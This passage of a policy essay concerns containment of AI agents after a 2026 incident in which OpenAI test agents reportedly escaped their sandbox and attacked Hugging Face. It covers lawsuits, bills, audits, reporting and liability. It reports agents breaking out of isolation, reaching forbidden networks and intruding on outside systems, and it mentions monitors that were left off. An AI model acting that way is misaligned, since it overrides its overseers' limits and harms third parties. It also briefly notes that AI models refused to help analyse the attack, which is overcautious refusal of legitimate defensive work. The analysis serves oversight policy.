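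Transformer, an AI policy publication, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although it would still need President Trump's signature. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act have sponsors from both parties, which should help them get reintroduced. Even if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act early in 2027, developers would not have to publish their frameworks until at least a year later.

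### California's suit against OpenAI

California is already trying to hold a developer liable for poor isolation under laws that were not written for AI. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. He brought the case under the state's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

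The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but supervised them too little and tested them in a "flawed and exploitable" environment. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed protections during testing, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. According to the complaint, the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable.

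In the complaint, Bonta also argues that OpenAI deceived the public when it gave assurances that it tested models in secure sandboxes under constant monitoring. This claim does not depend on a law requiring sandboxes, because a company can be liable for falsely describing safeguards it chose to adopt. On its own, liability for deception could lead developers to promise less. The nuisance claim, by contrast, concerns the danger to the public, regardless of what OpenAI promised.

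Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents and that it answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. If the figures are right, the public may learn little about failures when a developer decides which ones to disclose, though the incidents may vary greatly in seriousness.

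OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that California's suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the Attorney General's office.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged practices, remove the danger, repay any money it obtained improperly and give up any resulting profits. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. They could be far larger if it counted each person whom OpenAI had misled. For isolation, a court order would matter more than the penalties,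 because it could require specific changes to how OpenAI runs its tests.

In early December, the case was still at its first stage and the allegations were unproven. The FRONTIER Act would probably not block such a suit, because the unfair-competition and nuisance laws apply to businesses generally.

### The instruments compared by duty

The table separates four duties that an effective rule on isolation might include. "Implied" means isolation would be a natural way to meet a broader duty. "None reported" means published accounts of a bill describe no such duty.

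| Instrument and status | Isolate | Test the isolation | Report failures | Retain the power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | Implied by the duties on cybersecurity and systemic risk | Not specified; providers must evaluate the model | Serious incidents, without undue delay | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| EU code of practice, voluntary | Lists sandboxes as one protection for weights | Security testing, not specific to sandboxes | Serious cybersecurity breaches within five days | Signatories commit to withhold or withdraw models with unacceptable risks |
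| California's SB 53, in force | Implied by the duty to manage risks from internal use | No | Within 15 days, but loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Implied at most | No | Within 72 hours | No |
| NIST's work on agents and the joint agency guidance, voluntary | No duty for private companies | No duty for private companies | No duty for private companies | No duty for private companies |
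| FRONTIER Act, proposed | Implied; an emergency order could require it | Outside assessors could test it but would not have to | Within 72 hours, including loss of control without injury | The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model |
| AI Kill Switch Act, proposed | None reported | None reported | Yes, with forensic records | Yes, and the government could order a shutdown |
| Stop Rogue AI Act, proposed | Depends on the standards NIST would write | Standards would cover evaluating agents' security | Standards would cover logs; no duty to report incidents reported | None reported |

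## Whether containment belongs in engineering practice or in public policy

Existing laws leave most decisions about isolation to the companies that build and run AI agents. Whether that should change depends on who should set the requirement, who should check that a sandbox meets it, and who should pay when it fails. These could be different parties. For example, engineers could choose the method, an outside auditor could test it, and the developer could compensate anyone its agents harmed. In the 2026 incident, OpenAI set its own requirement and checked its own sandbox, while Hugging Face had to clean up after the intrusion.

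Whether containment belongs in engineering practice or in public policy depends largely on who bears the risk. If the developer in the bug-fix example runs an agent without a sandbox and loses uncommitted work, the developer bears the loss for a risk they chose to take, but strangers could be harmed if the agent publishes altered code to a package registry.

### The case for engineering practice

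Most of the faults behind the 2026 incidents were familiar, such as a shared credential and a test network that nobody had confirmed was closed. Engineers know how to fix such faults, which suggests that the remedy is better engineering. Dan Guido of Trail of Bits called OpenAI's incident "a containment failure with the safeties turned off", and Jake Williams of IANS Research, a security advisory firm, called it a massive control failure.

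In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026), a law professor, accepts that OpenAI had contained its models badly and concludes that Congress should act for that very reason. She wants mandatory incident reporting, independent audits of containment, liability for harm to third parties and security standards for internal hacking tests. She is wary of kill switches, which she thinks address a different problem, a machine too powerful to control. Governments write fire codes even though most house fires have ordinary causes, so the cause of a containment failure doesn't settle who should set the requirements.

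A related argument is that the necessary tools already exist. Anthropic found standard isolation software dependable across its products. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reviewed more than 80 comments that NIST received on agent security. Commenters most often recommended least privilege, isolation and supervision of agents while they run. If engineers already agree on what to do, a legal duty might add only paperwork.

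OpenAI had the tools and knowledge to contain the agents. On 1 July, a week before they regained internet access, one of its engineers told a conference that an overzealous model might try to take control of the system it ran on. The Stack reports that he recommended microVMs, but the agents got out through the package service. Jason Keirstead of LangGuard AI, a security company, told The Stack that the agents had never needed access to that service. Someone outside the sandbox could have put the packages in a read-only location for them.

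OpenAI also had monitors that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. According to OpenAI, these covered a significant majority of its internal coding agents but not the tests that led to the attack. Its usual ChatGPT instructions and harness could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Some safeguards had a reason to be off, because the tests measured the models' full ability, but monitoring would not have interfered with that measurement.

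Warnings did not stop the work either. Staff noticed forbidden internet access in May, and The Stack reports that the Financial Times found OpenAI had been warned its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. OpenAI's problem was less a lack of tools than a failure to use them and to act on what staff saw. An outside requirement might have helped, but only if it was strict enough. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox, so merely requiring a tested sandbox would probably have changed nothing.

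Perhaps the best argument for engineering practice is that agents change faster than rules. In a March filing to NIST, Anthropic (2026) warned that prescriptive rules could lock in particular designs before anyone knows which are most secure. It preferred that industry-led bodies write open standards, and cited MCP, the protocol that connects models to outside tools. Anthropic released MCP in late 2024, and much of the industry had adopted it by the time Anthropic gave it to the Linux Foundation about a year later. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), a non-profit supported by AI companies, also welcomed voluntary guidelines.

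MCP is a mixed example, because it spread faster than its security matured. Mallah (2026), in *NIST RFI Response*, a filing for the Future of Life Institute, notes that MCP still lacks a mature way to verify an agent's identity. Because any guideline will describe older systems by the time it takes effect, Mallah wants NIST to treat advanced agents as untrusted until someone has shown otherwise. The worry about locking in designs applies mainly to rules that specify a method, such as a particular kind of virtual machine, and much less to rules that specify what an agent must not be able to reach.

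Anthropic also argued that market incentives broadly favour security, because large companies and regulated industries demand it before they will use agents for sensitive work. But those customers are paying to protect themselves. Hugging Face was not a customer for OpenAI's test environment and had no way to demand that it be secure. In the same filing, Anthropic acknowledged that incentives for the tools that agents connect to currently reward "shipping fast and connecting broadly".

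### The case for public policy

In *Downwind of the Labs*, Mogull (2026) compares the incidents to industrial accidents. Governments regulate chemical plants because a leak can drift over a town whose residents have no contract with the plant. When a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million computers, the organisations directly affected had at least chosen the product, whereas Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. Mogull, chief analyst at the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, thinks the same danger will arise wherever organisations give agents credentials and network access.

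Harm to outsiders is a good reason for the law to be involved, but does not by itself justify new rules for AI. People can already sue over negligence, and California is using its general nuisance law against OpenAI. Mogull himself leaves room for self-regulation, and expects governments to intervene clumsily if the laboratories cannot show they are in control. Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), an open letter from dozens of campaign groups, argues that voluntary alliances are not enough because they cannot compel companies to join or ensure independent evaluation.

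Lawsuits also depend on victims knowing what happened. At least two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Toner (2026) argues that the public learned of the OpenAI incident only because both companies chose to disclose it. Toner directs a policy research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board.

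OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily published detailed reports, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that Meta disclosed an incident of its own. The companies' defenders can cite these reports as evidence that voluntary disclosure worked. The reports are evidence that some companies will disclose a serious incident once they know of it, but they don't show how many incidents companies missed or kept quiet. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's disclosure, and OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only after Hugging Face had published. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked OpenAI for its logs, and his office says the company did not release them.

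Competition is the third reason for public rules. A laboratory that delays a model to improve its sandbox may fall behind one that does not, even if both would prefer to be careful. A rule that binds every laboratory removes that disadvantage. Three state legislators who wrote AI safety laws have asked the leading companies to negotiate a joint pact on the pace of development, with outside verification. The legislators do not regard the pact as a replacement for government action, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

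The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which favours free markets, would also make cooperation easier, but by removing a legal obstacle. It asked NIST to encourage an antitrust exemption for companies that work together on AI safety and security. The exemption could help companies share information about weaknesses, but it would not require the least careful companies to do anything.

Rules can also weaken competition. Kahn and Forlini (2026) recount in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, accused the leading laboratories of seeking complicated safety rules that only they could follow. Wallsten and Oh Lam think regulatory capture is not yet a major concern for agent security, because many kinds of company compete in the field and none dominates. They worry more about the choice of standard. If NIST based its guidance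 on one company's system for identifying agents, every rival would have to build around it.

Governments may not be better at containment either. The UK AI Security Institute has considerable expertise, yet agents in its own tests still attacked real people. This is a serious objection to Senator Maria Cantwell's view that federal agencies should lead the testing of advanced models. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*, the policy researcher Asad Ramzanali supports her, arguing that the danger is too great for companies to certify themselves. Both may be right that companies should not judge their own models, but moving a hazardous test to a government laboratory doesn't make it less hazardous, and the government's sandbox would also need an independent check.

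Schneier makes a broader objection in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*. He considers attempts to control these models futile because national rules do not reach foreign developers and anyone can run an open model without safeguards. He wants policy to focus on defence instead. Hugging Face had to analyse the attack with a Chinese model because American ones refused to help.

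Schneier's argument is strong against rules meant to keep hacking ability out of attackers' hands, but weaker against a duty to isolate. If a law had required OpenAI to close its test network, Hugging Face would have been safer from OpenAI's agents, whatever developers in other countries did.

### Mixed arrangements

Many proposals divide the work between governments and engineers. A law can set an outcome and let engineers choose how to achieve it. For example, it could require developers to prevent an agent in a hacking test from reaching any system whose owner has not agreed to take part. One developer might comply by running tests offline and another by allowing only a few monitored connections.

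It is hard to tell whether a sandbox meets such a rule before it fails. Anthropic told NIST that the field lacks agreed ways to measure how secure an agent system is. It opposed mandated designs but accepted that regulators could, where appropriate, set expectations about measurement. Its position is therefore closer to that of regulation's supporters than its general preference for voluntary standards suggests. Until reliable measurements exist, a regulator could at least require developers to attempt the known escape routes from inside each sandbox and record the results.

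A law can also refer to a technical standard, so that engineers can update the details without new legislation. Toner and Mallah both point to biological laboratories, where stricter containment standards apply to more dangerous organisms. An equivalent for agents might require little for a coding assistant in a disposable sandbox but several independent barriers for a hacking test run without safeguards. Legislators have tended to follow industry practice. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of laws up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that state bills which mirrored what companies already did became law, while the strictest failed.

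Even a voluntary standard may become hard to refuse. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to use NIST's guidance as a benchmark for reasonable care, and government buyers and insurers to require it. The choice between voluntary and binding standards may therefore matter less than who writes them. ACT, a trade association for app developers, warned NIST that guidance designed around the resources of the largest companies could shut out small ones.

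#### Independent audits

An auditor can find an open connection before an agent does, but that depends largely on who chooses the auditor and what the auditor may examine. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework includes yearly audits by firms that the developers hire. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised the proposal for not stating the prerequisites for its audits and evaluations. For isolation, one prerequisite would be an agreed test for the auditor to apply. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) notes that OpenAI's report left open which standards and controls the industry should adopt.

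The outside investigation of the OpenAI incident shows how limited access to data can weaken an investigation. In a September letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms and provided data on only one week. The findings still differed from OpenAI's account, so even a limited investigation can be useful. But this one left out the earlier weeks, which mattered most for judging how OpenAI had responded to warnings. A law could give auditors a right to the records they request.

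#### Incident reporting

Incident reporting has unusually broad support. Klonick, Toner, Mallah and Casar all favour it, and OpenAI's federal proposal would make it mandatory for critical events. After the incident, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for mandatory disclosure of AI-driven attacks (Benzinga, *Hugging Face CEO Calls for Mandatory Disclosure of AI Cyberattacks*, 2026). Reporting leaves the method of isolation to engineers and gives them evidence they otherwise lack. Its main weakness is that companies can report only the incidents they notice.

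An incident is also hard to define. The US government's usual definition covers events that happen "without lawful authority". Anthropic gave NIST the example of an agent that is barred from the personnel system but works out employees' salaries from other documents it is allowed to read. The definition might not cover this harm because the agent didn't break into anything. A definition broad enough to include every such case could make serious incidents hard to find among trivial reports. For isolation, a narrower trigger would be an agent reaching any system outside its permitted scope, whether or not it did damage. That trigger would have covered OpenAI's agents by late May.

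#### Liability and insurance

Mallah thinks clear liability would do the most to make organisations adopt security practices, and believes existing law already provides for it. Klonick thinks liability is currently unclear. If developers had to pay for the harm their agents caused, they would have a reason to invest in isolating them and could decide for themselves how to do so.

Liability works less well when victims don't notice the harm. Suppose an agent does $10 million of damage, and the victim has a 1 in 4 chance of discovering it and tracing it to the developer. The developer's expected payment is 0.25 × $10 million, or $2.5 million. On financial grounds alone, it would invest in prevention as if the damage were a quarter of its true size. If d is the chance that the harm is discovered and traced, damages would have to be 1/d times the loss to restore the full incentive, which here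 means $40 million. Courts would struggle to estimate d. Mandatory reporting would raise it directly, so liability and reporting work better together.

Another option is compulsory insurance. An insurer would have a reason to inspect a developer's sandbox before setting the premium, and victims could be paid even if the developer went bankrupt. But insurers need records of past incidents to set prices, and there are still few. An insurer that could not tell a strong sandbox from a weak one would charge the same premium for both, so developers would save nothing on insurance by building the stronger one.

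### Aviation as a precedent

Advocates of AI regulation often cite aviation, but they refer to different parts of it. Mallah recommends its incident reporting and its investigations, which look for the causes of an accident instead of someone to blame. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refers to its safety approvals. In a June essay quoted by Coin Insider, he proposed mandatory outside audits for the most powerful models and government power to block or reverse a release, as with aircraft.

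The United States has had a confidential reporting system for aviation since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly, though not for accidents or crimes. The system has collected more than a million reports, so people do report their own errors when it is safe.

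The effect of voluntary reporting on aviation accidents is hard to establish. Flying on US airlines has become much safer since the 1970s, but aircraft, navigation and training also improved, so reporting can't explain all of the change. The number of reports doesn't measure how common a problem is, since people choose whether to send one.

The most useful lesson for AI may be to take reports from individuals as well as companies, as aviation does. Most AI proposals place the duty to report on the company. OpenAI's staff saw signs of the message board weeks before the company's leaders understood it. A confidential channel outside the company might have brought those signs to someone who recognised their importance. Aviation also suggests that the law can protect a person who reports a near miss without excusing a company that causes an accident.

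The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX is a reason for caution about auditors whom AI developers choose and pay. The FAA delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing all 346 people on board, and regulators around the world then grounded the model. An approval system can therefore fail when the checker depends on the company being checked. The comparison is limited because an agent's break-in, unlike an air crash, may leave no obvious trace.

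### Where the named positions differ

| Position | Who sets the requirement | Who checks it | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March filing | Industry-led bodies, with advice from NIST | Developers and customers, using shared tests | Companies share what they learn |
| Amodei, June essay | The government | Outside auditors | The government can block or reverse a release |
| OpenAI's federal proposal | Federal law | Auditors the developer hires, while NIST's AI centre evaluates models | The developer reports critical events |
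| Klonick | Congress | Independent auditors | Mandatory reports, and liability to outsiders |
| Mallah | NIST, reinforced by federal purchasing rules | Assessors with no commercial interest in the system | Mandatory reports, and liability under existing law |
| Toner | The government | Regular tests of the best models inside each company, and perhaps resident examiners | Incident reports that other companies can learn from |

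Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested a standards body that companies would join voluntarily at first. Membership would become mandatory once the body's safety assessments had proved reliable.

Some companies have moved towards regulation. Anthropic urged NIST to favour measurement over mandates, and three months later Quartz (2026) reported the company's call for "more serious and binding regulation of AI". The two positions are compatible because the NIST filing concerned the design of agents in general, while the later proposal concerned models that could cause mass harm. In August, OpenAI asked California for more regulation after its own cybersecurity incidents (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Sam Altman got caught trespassing* (2026) treated OpenAI's interest in regulation as a bid for monopoly. A company's motive is a reason to examine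 its proposal closely, but it doesn't show whether the rule would work.

The two companies' proposals differ most clearly on whether the government could block a model's release. Amodei would allow it, while OpenAI would let NIST's centre evaluate models and recommend changes but not veto a release. But for containment, a veto over releases comes late. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never meant for release, and the attack happened during a test of the kind that regulators might require before approving a release. Requiring more tests without setting conditions for the sandbox could increase the danger.

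Toner's proposals address this gap more directly because they cover models that companies use internally. She would start with the usual pre-release tests on each company's best internal model, perhaps every quarter. Those tests would also need a secure environment. In the longer term, she suggests resident examiners, like the regulators who work inside large banks. They could help more with isolation, since an examiner could inspect a sandbox before a test began and ask why nobody had stopped a run after an alert.
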